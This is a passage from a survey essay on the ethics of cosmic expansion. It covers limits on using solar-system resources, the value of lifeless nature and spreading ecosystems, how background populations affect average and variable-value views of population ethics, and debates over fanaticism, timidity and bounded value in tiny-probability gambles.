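But people who agree about future generations can still disagree about what should eventually happen to the other seven-eighths. If nobody may ever use them, an economy that keeps growing will run out of permitted material at one-eighth, 60 years earlier than it would without the limit. The reserve protects future people only if it makes them slow down in time, or if they can draw on it in an emergency. Elvis and Milligan say that people might reasonably set the limit aside once growth is no longer exponential, or once there is a reliable way to stop it. Their argument therefore supports treating one-eighth as a warning line better than it supports a permanent reserve.

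On a linear view, a warning line is acceptable because a crisis that ended civilisation would lose far more value than a delay. A permanent reserve in the solar system could also be justified, as could a small preserve for existing life, if it made settling the rest very slightly more likely. Applying the same rule to the whole affectable universe would mean giving up 17.5 billion of its 20 billion galaxies, and on a linear view seven-eighths of the achievable value, a loss that very few benefits could outweigh.

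The argument about doubling times also fails at that scale, because nobody can expand faster than light. If a civilisation spreads at a steady speed, the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. Ignoring the expansion of space, it would reach an eighth of its final volume halfway through its expansion, so it would have as long again to prepare for the end of growth. Use within each newly settled system could still grow exponentially, so a local warning line might be useful there.

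A limit of one eighth leaves three doublings before everything is used, which take about 105 years at 2 per cent growth but only 22 years at 10 per cent. Elvis and Milligan accept that reasonable people may choose a different limit, though they think it should allow for at least two doublings. They reject a sixteenth or a thirty-second because small errors in the growth rate produce large errors in long forecasts, so an early warning might look like a false alarm. This is a reason to distrust the predicted date of exhaustion, but people can measure how much they have already used without a forecast. A better reason not to set a lower limit is that each halving of what people may use adds only one more doubling time.

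Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who has worked on protecting other planets from contamination, told Scientific American that the general attitude was fantastic but that such a specific number went "too far too quickly". Milligan called the principle an invitation to dialogue and said he would be surprised if people a century or two from now lived by reasons that make sense to us.

Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could enforce limits across the entire solar system. They would rather have the parties negotiate trade-offs, so that heavier use in one place requires more restraint elsewhere. If settlers needed more than an eighth of Mars, for example, a larger share of the asteroids could become off-limits. Regulators could also count each tonne mined from Ceres, the largest asteroid, as two tonnes to encourage mining elsewhere.

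Elvis and Milligan admit that carbon trading, which works in a similar way, has led to abuses. Their system also needs some way to stop miners who ignore it. A miner who breaks the limit while others keep to it gets the gains, but everyone shares the loss of braking distance. Agreeing early may make cooperation easier, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break the limit.

### Value in lifeless places

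Some people would protect other planets even if no future generation needed their materials. *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (Rolston 1986) questions the common view that Earth is valuable and the space around it worthless. The Sun powers life on Earth, and earlier stars made the elements in our bodies, so the processes that produced everything we value operate far beyond our planet. Rolston regards nature as an inventive system that produces diversity, order and value on its own. He would preserve six kinds of place: those that seem to deserve a proper name, and those with exotic extremes, historical interest, creative potential, beauty or the power to transform the people who encounter them.

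The argument from origins shows that the stars that made life possible were useful to us, but not that a barren moon with no part in that history is valuable now. Supporters of lifeless nature can appeal instead to a familiar thought experiment in environmental philosophy, in which the last living human spends her final days blowing up canyons and levelling mountains. Many people feel that she does something wrong, even though nobody will ever miss the canyons or mountains.

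The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 1999 that making Mars habitable would display two vices, hubris and insensitivity to beauty (reported in Lo Sapio 2026, *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle and the Moral Value of Becoming a Multiplanetary Species*). His objection concerns the character of the people who do it, so it doesn't require the canyons to have value. It can therefore apply to the first planet they alter as much as to the billionth, and it gives no obvious way to calculate how many planets would be too many.

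Planetary parks are the most practical proposal of this kind. In *A Planetary Park system for Mars*, Cockell and Horneck (2004) worried that microbes and spacecraft parts would spoil sites of scientific importance and natural beauty, because explorers most want to visit those sites. They suggested seven parks to start with and thought the Moon could have parks too. According to *Planetary Parks Proposed For Mars Conservation*, one would protect the Martian ice cap and another would protect Olympus Mons, the largest volcano in the solar system.

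The rules Elvis and Milligan list would require visitors to take their waste away, keep to fixed routes and landing areas, and sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles. The rules would also ban uncrewed craft from landing, which Elvis and Milligan find odd because a robot would surely pollute less than a crew. Martian dust storms can also carry microbes across the planet, so a park might keep its landscape but not remain biologically pristine.

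Parks limit where people may go, but not how much they may take in total. In *"Planetary parks" could protect space wilderness*, Cockell told CBS News that establishing parks could also help identify areas that should be free of regulation and open to business.

Whether lifeless nature gives us a reason to leave most of the cosmos alone depends on how its value grows with quantity. Suppose all planets are alike, an untouched one is worth w and a settled one is worth v. If we settle a share x of them, the average value per planet is

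v × x + w × (1 − x).

When both kinds of value are linear, the best choice is to settle every planet if v is greater than w, and none if w is greater. A share in between can be best only if v and w are exactly equal. A mixed policy makes sense if only some planets are worth more untouched, or if at least one kind of value levels off. Rolston's list and the Martian parks both pick out special places. Preserving good examples of each kind of landscape is a satiable value, which a small part of the cosmos could satisfy. The reason to leave distant galaxies untouched is much stronger for someone who thinks every barren planet is valuable, however many others remain.

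### Spreading ecosystems instead

An environmentalist can also favour expansion. Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*, holds that the most valuable thing we know of is Earth's whole living system and its continuing history, including humans. She argues that if one such system is extraordinarily valuable, many different ones would be better still. Life confined to Earth also has a limited future, since the Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable. She therefore thinks refusing to expand would unfairly punish all the other life, which could otherwise continue, for what a few generations of one species have done.

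Owe, who with Baum proposed preserving Earth and optimising the rest of the cosmos, gives lifeless nature some value but puts life from Earth first when they conflict. People could make some planets habitable and leave billions of others as they are, or build Earth-like habitats from scratch. She thinks building new habitats might involve less moral loss, because it would leave existing planets alone. She wants whole ecosystems to flourish, so sending out only microbes would not be enough for her. The chemist Michael Mautner, whose ethics Lo Sapio also discusses, values the spread of life itself, even in its simplest forms.

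Owe's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that respecting nature always means leaving it alone, but it gives less guidance about when to stop spreading life. If each new living world adds as much value as the last, leaving billions of planets barren is a loss that needs its own justification. If diversity is what matters, later worlds may add less value as they come to resemble earlier ones, though evolution could keep producing new forms for a very long time.

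The case also depends on whether the ecosystems would be good for the animals in them. Someone who objects to a wildlife reserve because of the suffering in it would object far more strongly to a greener universe. Owe lists minimising suffering as one of the challenges of designing a new Earth, but a design that removed hunger, disease and predators would no longer reproduce the natural system she wants to continue.

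### Conditions on expansion

Recent work has also asked whether humanity should expand into space at all for now. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues for giving up many space ambitions because they increase the risk of human extinction. He fears that weapons in space would make nuclear war more likely, that people could redirect asteroids towards Earth, that running space infrastructure might require an authoritarian world state, and that a Mars colony might eventually go to war with Earth. If he is right about the risks, his argument is very important on a linear view, since humanity would lose every galaxy by going extinct. In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Milligan (2024) accepts that there are some dangers but finds no compelling case against expansion. He replies that every available future carries high risk, and that studying other planets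 can help us understand Earth's changing climate.

Lo Sapio takes a position between those who see settling other worlds as a duty and those who would put all our effort into protecting Earth. He thinks investment in space can be justified as insurance for humanity, provided that it strengthens our obligations to the only planet that now sustains us and that people don't treat it as an escape from Earth or a substitute for it. These conditions could rule out a hurried settlement on Mars that diverts money and attention from problems at home. But they don't limit how much of the cosmos we use, so a civilisation that looked after Earth well could satisfy them and still settle every galaxy within reach.

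## Average and variable-value theories in a very large universe: a result of 2020

On the average and variable-value views, one more flourishing galaxy seems to be worth little or nothing to a civilisation that already has many, if its inhabitants are no happier than everyone else. In a paper first circulated in 2020, Tarsney and Thomas argue that this reasoning leaves out the lives we can't affect. If there are enough such lives, both theories rank our options almost exactly as a linear view does.

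Tarsney and Thomas examine what they call "arguments from astronomical scale". In these arguments, one course of action makes far more difference to the value of the world than another because it affects far more individuals. Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk is an example. Such arguments seem to need the total view, or at least a theory that adds up lives in a similar way, and Tarsney and Thomas ask whether they do.

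### Theories that add and theories that don't

A theory is additive if the value of a population is a sum with one term for each individual:

V(X) = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ),

where the w's are the wellbeing of the n individuals in population X. The total view and critical-level views both have this form. So does prioritarianism, which uses a curve f that rises less and less steeply, so that a given improvement counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

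On an additive theory, people who will have the same lives whatever we do add the same amount to every option, so we can ignore them. But they can change which option is better on non-additive theories, such as the average and variable-value views. Many egalitarian theories are also non-additive, because one person's effect on equality depends on how everyone else is doing.

Tarsney and Thomas call the unaffected lives the background population. Strictly, for each level of wellbeing, it contains the smallest number of individuals that would exist at that level under any of our options. It can therefore include future animals whose identities depend on what we do, as long as about the same number will exist at each level whatever we choose.

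### The convergence result

Let Z be the background population, and let X and Y be two populations we could add to it. A non-additive theory N converges with an additive theory A if the following holds for every X and Y:

if X is better than Y on theory A, then X + Z is better than Y + Z on theory N, once Z is large enough.

The result applies to worlds with finitely many individuals, and only to theories that rank populations by how many individuals there are at each level of wellbeing. How large Z must be depends on X and Y. If A ranks X and Y as equally good, the result doesn't determine how N ranks them.

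| Non-additive theory | Additive theory it converges with | What stays fixed as the background grows |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | Critical-level view, with the background average as its level | Average wellbeing |
| Variable-value views | The same critical-level view | Average wellbeing |
| Total or average wellbeing minus a penalty for inequality | Usually a form of prioritarianism | The whole distribution of wellbeing |

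For the egalitarian theories in the last row, the penalty for inequality has to vary smoothly with the distribution of wellbeing. The result is prioritarian if, according to the theory, making anyone better off is also always an improvement and a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse. One such theory starts with total wellbeing and subtracts, for each person, a quarter of the average gap between two people's wellbeing. If everyone in a huge background population has a wellbeing of 40, an extra point of wellbeing counts three times as much for someone below 40 as for someone above it.

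Tarsney and Thomas also prove a stronger version of the result, which covers how much better one outcome is than another. As the background grows, the ratio between any two differences in value approaches the ratio the additive theory gives. Evaluating gambles requires this version because it depends on the sizes of those differences.

### A worked example

Suppose we can add either a billion people with a wellbeing of 60 or ten billion with a wellbeing of 45. If nobody else ever exists, the average view favours the smaller population, because 60 is more than 45. The table shows the overall average when there is also a background population with an average wellbeing of 40.

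| Size of background | Average after adding 10⁹ people at 60 | Average after adding 10¹⁰ people at 45 | Better on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | Smaller population |
| 10⁹ | 50 | 44.5 | Smaller population |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 43.3 | 43.3 | Equal |
| 10¹¹ | 40.20 | 40.45 | Larger population |
| 10¹⁵ | 40.00002 | 40.00005 | Larger population |

With a background of 10¹⁵, the smaller population raises the average by about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the larger one by about 5 × 10⁻⁵. In general, adding n people with an average wellbeing of a to a background of size Z and average c raises the overall average by

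n × (a − c)/(n + Z).

The numerator of this fraction is the critical-level formula, with the background average as the critical level. Here it comes to 20 billion for the smaller population and 50 billion for the larger. When Z is far larger than either population, the denominator is almost the same for both, so the ranking depends on the numerator. Tarsney and Thomas derive the size of Z beyond which the two theories must agree. In this example it is five billion, fewer than the number of people alive today.

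For variable-value views, the result depends on how soon the size factor flattens out. Suppose the factor is n/(n + k), where n is the population size, and the background population is 10¹⁵. If k is ten billion, the factor is within about one part in 100,000 of its ceiling, so new people can hardly change it and matter only through the average. If k is 10²⁰, the factor still grows almost linearly, and the theory agrees with the total view instead. For this formula, the effective critical level is c × Z/(Z + k), where Z is the background population and c is its average welfare. This level is between zero and c if c is positive. Whatever k is, value is close to linear in the number of new lives as long as the new population is small compared with Z + k.

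The average view also no longer avoids the repugnant conclusion, which was one of its main attractions. Suppose the background consists of 10¹⁵ individuals with an average wellbeing of zero. Adding ten billion people at 90 then raises the average by about 0.0009, but adding ten trillion people at 0.1 raises it by about 0.001, so the average view prefers the second addition. Tarsney and Thomas call this "Repugnant Addition" and find it nearly as hard to accept as Parfit's original conclusion.

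When the background population has a positive average welfare, the average view implies a version of the sadistic conclusion. If the background average is 40, for example, the view implies that adding ten billion people at 39 is worse than adding a hundred million at −50. An additive theory of the kind the paper defines implies either the repugnant conclusion or its sadistic counterpart, but the average view implies the "addition" version of both, depending on the background.

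### When the background is better off

The formula also implies that the average view opposes expansion if a is below c, because every additional group of people then lowers the average, and larger groups lower it more.

Suppose the background average is 50 instead of 40. Adding the billion people at 60 still improves the world, but adding the ten billion at 45 makes it worse. If the background average is 70, adding either group makes the world worse, so we should add neither. Someone who accepts the average view should then want our descendants to settle no new galaxies, even though the people there would have good lives and nobody else would lose anything. Each new galaxy settled would add steadily to the loss, just as it would add steadily to the gain on the total view.

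A large background population therefore makes scale matter again, but it doesn't determine whether adding lives makes things better or worse. The average view favours adding lives only if they are better than the background average, which nobody has measured.

### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas start with creatures that have already lived on Earth. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that comes to 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. They consider this very conservative, since most wild animals die much younger than that rate implies.

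| Who is in the background | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Humans who have ever lived | 10¹¹ |
| Mammals since the dinosaurs, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons | 10¹³ |
| The same mammals, each counted as a fiftieth of a person | 10¹⁶ |
| The same mammals, unweighted | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Vertebrates over the last 500 million years | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The weighted figures are for people who think a mouse should count for less than a person. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that such weights are compatible with impartiality, but even the smallest weighted figure is a thousand times the present human population.

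They are much less confident about life elsewhere. The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach, and may be vastly larger, so if civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of them should be beyond our reach. Their combined population would be far larger than anything our descendants could add, but these civilisations are speculative.

Tarsney and Thomas test how much the size of the background population matters by asking how much wellbeing people alive today should give up to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They suppose that there are ten billion people now with an average wellbeing of 1, and that 10¹⁷ more with an average of 2 will live if we avoid catastrophe. The risk is 50 per cent, and average wellbeing in the background is zero. With no background population, someone who maximises the expected average should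 give up at most two billionths of present wellbeing to reduce the risk by one in a billion. With a background population of 10¹³, the limit is four millionths. With 10²⁰ it is 2 per cent, almost exactly the same as on the critical-level view.

That future population stays on Earth. Settling space would add so many more people that past animals would no longer be a large background. If common-sense utopia keeps its hundred billion people for a billion years and each lives for a century, a total of 10¹⁸ people will live there. Five hundred stars with that many people each would match the number of vertebrates in Earth's past. If those vertebrates are the whole background, the average view gives the saturating curve r/(r + 500), where r is the number of stars settled. Settling the Milky Way would then provide practically all the achievable gain.

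Distant civilisations could make the curve nearly straight across the whole affectable universe. If the background population were a hundred times as large as the greatest population we could create, settling half the reachable galaxies would achieve about 50.2 per cent of the gain from settling all of them. But the background average would then be the average in those civilisations. If our descendants were typical, a and c would be about equal, and expansion would hardly change the average. Expansion would be clearly good only if we had some reason to expect our descendants to live better than most other beings in the universe.

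Uncertainty about the background weakens the case further. Tarsney and Thomas show that expected-value comparisons converge when a sufficiently large background is certain, but they leave uncertainty about its features for later work. On the average view, the same new population makes much more difference in a nearly empty universe than in a crowded one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the background consists only of Earth's past animals, and a 90 per cent chance that it is a hundred times our greatest possible population. Suppose also that our descendants would be better off than the background by the same amount in both cases. Settling the Milky Way would then provide about 92 per cent of the expected gain from settling everything. Tarsney and Thomas assume that average utilitarians should maximise the expected average, and a different rule for uncertainty could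 change the result.

The convergence result is more secure for smaller-scale choices, because past mammals are a large background population relative to almost any policy that affects only people alive now or soon. When the choice is whether to settle one galaxy or billions, the result depends on the existence of aliens, which nobody has observed.

### Should remote lives affect what we do?

Many people find it absurd that the wellbeing of ancient animals, or of beings in galaxies we can never reach, could determine whether we should create more people. The same problem arises for anyone who gives extra value to the last members of a species. Suppose someone thinks it is worse for elephants to fall from 1,000 to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. If a million elephants live on a planet just beyond the region we could ever affect, her principle seems to imply that she should pay less to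 save the last thousand on Earth, even though those thousand are no different. If the universe is infinite and random fluctuations occasionally assemble an elephant somewhere, the last thousand on Earth may have no special value.

One response is that she cares about elephants on Earth, and that a distant population doesn't make their extinction less of a loss. Another is to count distant elephants only to the extent that she could interact with them. But then the same elephants would change in value if she boarded a spaceship and left them behind for ever.

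The value of some goods can reasonably depend on remote facts. Burning a manuscript, for example, is worse if no other copy exists anywhere. Such dependence is harder to accept for wellbeing, because a person's happiness is worth no less to her when there are happy strangers in another galaxy. A defender of the average view can reply that the view was always about the average across the whole world, so remote lives should matter. That reply is consistent, but it implies that we can't make decisions about our own future without knowing how life elsewhere is going.

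Someone could instead apply the average view only to beings living in the part of the universe her choice can still influence. Bostrom calls this a causal domain restriction. It excludes both past animals and unreachable civilisations. Tarsney and Thomas object that it also abandons the attractive idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better.

They add that it can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann (the names are added here) must create either one person at 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after his choice. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann chooses the person at 0, Bob ignores that life because it is over, and creates the one person at 6 for the higher average. Ann's average is then 3. If she chooses the person at −1, Bob has to count that life, so three people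 at 5 give him a higher average than one at 6. The average is then 3.5 for both of them, so Ann creates the person whose life is bad. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which would have given Ann an average of 3.75 and Bob 5.

The restriction may not remove the background either. Most decisions hardly change how many wild animals will live at each level of wellbeing over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate their number at 10¹² mammals. That background is large for most present choices but negligible for the settlement of galaxies.

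If our choices depend on remote lives, outsiders can also manipulate us. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view, and everyone in Andromeda accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed enormous numbers of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. This would bring the background average close to zero, and we would begin to act like total utilitarians, even though our beliefs about population ethics hadn't changed. By our own standards, the new animals might have made the universe worse. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since nearly everyone can be exploited in some way. And if the background is already vast, the Andromedans could hardly change its average.

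### If the universe is infinite

An infinite universe may seem ideal for the convergence result, because the background would be larger than any population we could create. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that when two infinite worlds differ only in a finite part, supporters of the average view should compare them by applying the critical-level formula to that part, with the background average as the critical level.

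An infinite population may not have an average. One can take the average within a sphere and let the sphere grow, but this works only if the average converges to the same value wherever the sphere is centred. Suppose happy and miserable regions alternate in shells around us, each with ten times the population of the one before. The average then never stops swinging between high and low, because each new shell has far more people than everything inside it. This may not happen if the universe is roughly uniform on large scales, though people can still dispute whether growing spheres are the right way to measure the average.

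The total view also has trouble with infinite worlds, because total wellbeing may be infinite or undefined whatever we do. Its supporters can often compare two such worlds without a background average, by adding up the differences for each individual. Supporters of the average view need that average to tell whether creating another happy person is good or bad.

### Which theories escape

Someone who wants the value of further galaxies to level off can avoid the effect of the background by valuing only the difference her own civilisation makes. On this difference-making view, r in the curve r/(r + 1) would be the number of stars we settle, regardless of what already exists elsewhere. The first flourishing solar system we create would then have half the possible value, even if the universe already contained trillions. But she would no longer be ranking whole universes by how good they are,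 and such views have other serious problems.

Geometric rank-discounting is one exception among theories that do rank whole universes. It orders people from worst off to best off and gives each less weight than the one before by a fixed proportion. Suppose the background is a huge number of people at wellbeing level 100. The theory then ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes after everyone in the background and her wellbeing has almost no weight. No additive theory that assigns each life a single number matches its rankings for large backgrounds, because the worse off get something close to absolute priority. The theory can even have the implication, which Tarsney and Thomas call "crazy", that adding one excellent life, slightly below the best in the background, is so bad that no number of still better lives could make up for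 it.

Rank-discounting is less extreme if the weights never fall below some positive minimum. Such a theory converges with the total view, provided no new person is worse off than the worst-off individuals in the background.

Tarsney and Thomas leave open what happens to theories on which some populations are incomparable, and to theories that count only effects on particular people. Views that cap the total value of the universe need separate treatment, although they too can be nearly linear over the small part of the total we can affect.

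## Gambling for vast futures: the case for a ceiling on value, 2021 to 2025

If value grows close to linearly with how much of the affectable universe is used, some alarming gambles count as improvements. Suppose humanity can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future that fills every reachable galaxy, and extinction otherwise. If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, the gamble's expected value is that of 200,000 flourishing galaxies, while the utopia's value is that of one flourishing solar system. If each galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, the gamble is 2 × 10¹⁶ times as good on a linear view.

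Many people would think it reckless to accept the gamble. They would be right if value had a ceiling near the value of one happy solar system, but such a ceiling has strange consequences, and there may be other good reasons to refuse.

### A chain of attractive bets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth, so she keeps accepting. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is below one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

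The exact numbers don't matter. If each trade keeps 99 per cent of the chance, a thousand trades leave about 4 in 100,000. Every step looks like an excellent bet, yet together they exchange a sure good for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas, who first circulated the argument as a working paper in 2021, conclude that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

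- recklessness: for any sure payoff and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better;
- timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a very slight cut in its probability;
- non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, there is always a larger payoff that makes the next small cut in probability worthwhile. A finite number of small cuts leads from certainty to any chance above zero, and transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they accept that their argument is some reason to do so.

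For anyone who ranks prospects by expected value, recklessness means that value has no ceiling, and timidity means that it has one. Suppose that the value of r flourishing solar systems is r/(r + 1), and that each trade multiplies their number by ten but reduces the probability of success to 99 per cent of what it was. Someone who starts with one solar system gains expected value from the first two trades. The resulting 100 solar systems already have just over 99 per cent of the maximum possible value, so no larger number, even a trillion galaxies' worth, would justify reducing the probability by another 1 per cent.

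The paradox has less force in a cosmos of limited size. Tenfold trades would run out after about 21 steps, when the ticket would offer about an 81 per cent chance of the whole affectable universe. The devil would need about 1,150 trades to bring the chance down to 0.001 per cent in 1 per cent cuts, and each trade could add only about 4 per cent more stars. One can refuse some of those trades without being absurdly timid. So the chain doesn't by itself force anyone to bet common-sense utopia on a 0.001 per cent chance, though it does force a hard choice about payoffs without limit.

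### What a ceiling implies

Beckstead and Thomas find that timid theories also go wrong in more ordinary-looking cases. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An upgraded machine would save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it fails and saves only 999. The next upgrade would save 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each machine seems clearly better than the last. After a thousand upgrades, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives but nobody if it fails, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 to 9.9 per cent. A theory that is timid at that point implies that at least one of the machines is no better than the one before it.

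A ceiling can also lead to extreme caution with ordinary probabilities. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life come very close to the ceiling. One coin-flip bet gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Near the ceiling, the additional years are worth so little that one extra second of misery outweighs them, so the first bet is better.

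If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, remote lives affect which option is better, as they do on the average view. For example, one option might create one new flourishing solar system for certain, while another has a 10 per cent chance of creating twenty. On the curve r/(r + 1), the certain option is better in an otherwise empty universe. If seventeen flourishing solar systems already exist beyond our reach, the two options are equally good, and if there are more than seventeen, the gamble is better. Once there are about 100,000, even the 0.001 per cent gamble on the affectable universe is better than one solar system for certain. The ceiling therefore favours common-sense utopia over the gamble only if the rest of the universe is nearly empty of value. A difference-making view would avoid this dependence on remote lives.

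Even with a ceiling on value, a theory can still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a similarly wonderful past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the reports are true, the world is already close to the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, may therefore have a higher expected value than one that modestly benefits everyone.

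A theory can be timid without a ceiling by giving almost no weight to the most extreme outcomes when their combined probability is below some threshold. But then 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the threshold would be no better than one life at a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas also find a floor on badness even less plausible than a ceiling on goodness, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

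### Accepting tiny chances

Another response is to accept the reckless bets. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research, and although Wilkinson admits that his own intuition doesn't, he defends "fanaticism", which is nearly the same as recklessness but doesn't require infinite payoffs.

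He distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. People who treat small chances as zero will reject every long shot, whatever it offers. That is a good reason to doubt a quick refusal of a 0.001 per cent chance, but it has little bearing on bets with a 10 per cent chance.

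Wilkinson also gives arguments that don't start from expected value. One resembles the devil's chain. Another, according to a summary of his paper, is that if long shots stop being worthwhile at some point, then somewhere between certainty and a tiny chance there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than any payoff at the higher one, however small. Someone can avoid this by ranking gambles with the same structure differently at different scales, but Wilkinson regards that as inconsistent.

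The remaining arguments concern history. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before deciding how to help people today, because the value of past lives affects how she ranks her options. Wilkinson's "Indology" objection adds that she may know she would prefer the risky option whatever she discovered about an ancient civilisation, yet refuse it now because she hasn't done the research. This seems irrational in a way that mere dependence on the past does not.

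These arguments have met resistance. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the Indology argument along with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about remote places and times. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, answers Russell's and Goodsell's objections to the Egypt argument and maintains that its premises can be justified. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), argues that people did without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside whenever it leads to paradox. A civilisation could then refuse the devil's later offers without finding a flaw in the argument, but it would have no guidance about where to stop.

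### Why the standard axioms call for a ceiling

Defenders of fanaticism face a more technical difficulty when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows someone to construct a peculiar gamble. Take any payoff x₀. By recklessness, there is a payoff x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. There is also an x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Let gamble A give

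x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and in general xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ.

For every n, A is at least as good as a bare 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. So A is better than each of its own possible outcomes. A natural rule says that one prospect is better than another if it is better than everything the other could lead to. By that rule, A would be better than itself, which is impossible. A reckless theory must therefore violate either this rule or an even more basic one, which says that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

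The best-known example is the St Petersburg game, which gives 2ⁿ units of value with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible payoff adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The game also conflicts with continuity, one of the four conditions used to define value by gambles. Continuity requires that some chance of playing, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as a given guaranteed payoff. But if value is unbounded, any nonzero chance of playing is better than any guaranteed finite payoff, so the required chance doesn't exist. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965. If the standard conditions apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, value must have a ceiling.

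However, the argument doesn't determine where the ceiling is. Value could grow linearly up to 10³⁰ flourishing solar systems and only then level off. This would satisfy the axioms, but the 0.001 per cent gamble would be just as attractive as on an unbounded linear view. A defender of linear value can also reply that a finite affectable universe could never contain the larger prizes in gamble A.

That reply assumes we can be certain that the prizes are finite. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak further assumptions, reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. In their example, our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, but not certain, that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build an extremely good finite utopia or to search for a way to create infinite value. Reckless descendants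 would probably put nearly everything into the search and never stop, even though each failure made success less likely.

Believing that value has a ceiling may not be enough to avoid recklessness either. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is true, follows expected utility theory under that uncertainty, and prefers any option that all the theories she takes seriously agree is better. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that she must maximise a weighted sum of the theories' value functions. The sum has no ceiling if any one of those functions has none, however little weight that function gets.

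For payoffs of limited size, the result depends on how she compares units across theories. Suppose she gives 99 per cent weight to r/(r + 1) and 1 per cent to a linear view. She should take the 0.001 per cent gamble if she scales the two to agree about the value of one flourishing solar system, but keep the utopia if she scales them to agree about the value of the whole affectable universe. She can avoid the problem by acting only on the theory she finds most likely, but then she has to reject expected utility theory as a guide to moral uncertainty.

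### Declining bets without a ceiling

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) proposes a weaker rule than maximising expected value, on which choosing an option is irrational only if another available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.

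Considered alone, neither the 0.001 per cent gamble nor common-sense utopia dominates the other, because the gamble gives a better chance of enormous value and the utopia a better chance of moderate value. But someone who cares about the total value of the universe is adding to an amount she doesn't know, and this uncertainty can change which options are dominated. Tarsney proves that with enough of it, an option with higher expected value comes to dominate its rival. More uncertainty is needed when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, so it often remains permissible either to accept or to decline such bets.

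An example shows where the line falls. Measure value in flourishing solar systems, and suppose that uncertainty about the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a central peak and falls away exponentially on both sides. Let s be its scale, so a larger s means more uncertainty. A probability p of gaining V then dominates a sure gain of 1 exactly when

p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/s))/(1 − e^(−V/s)).

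For large s, the top of the fraction is about 1/s, while the bottom is always less than 1. So if p is below about 1/s, the gamble can't dominate, however large V is. For example, if s is 1,000, nobody is required to take a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

By the same formula, the 0.001 per cent gamble becomes compulsory once s exceeds about 100,000. Anyone who thinks the universe might contain billions of inhabited galaxies is far more uncertain than that. Under this distribution, Tarsney's rule may allow her to refuse a much smaller chance of filling the affectable universe, but it requires her to give up common-sense utopia for a 0.001 per cent chance. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the gamble would never dominate. Whether she may refuse it therefore depends on how likely she thinks extremely good or bad backgrounds are, which is very hard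 to estimate.

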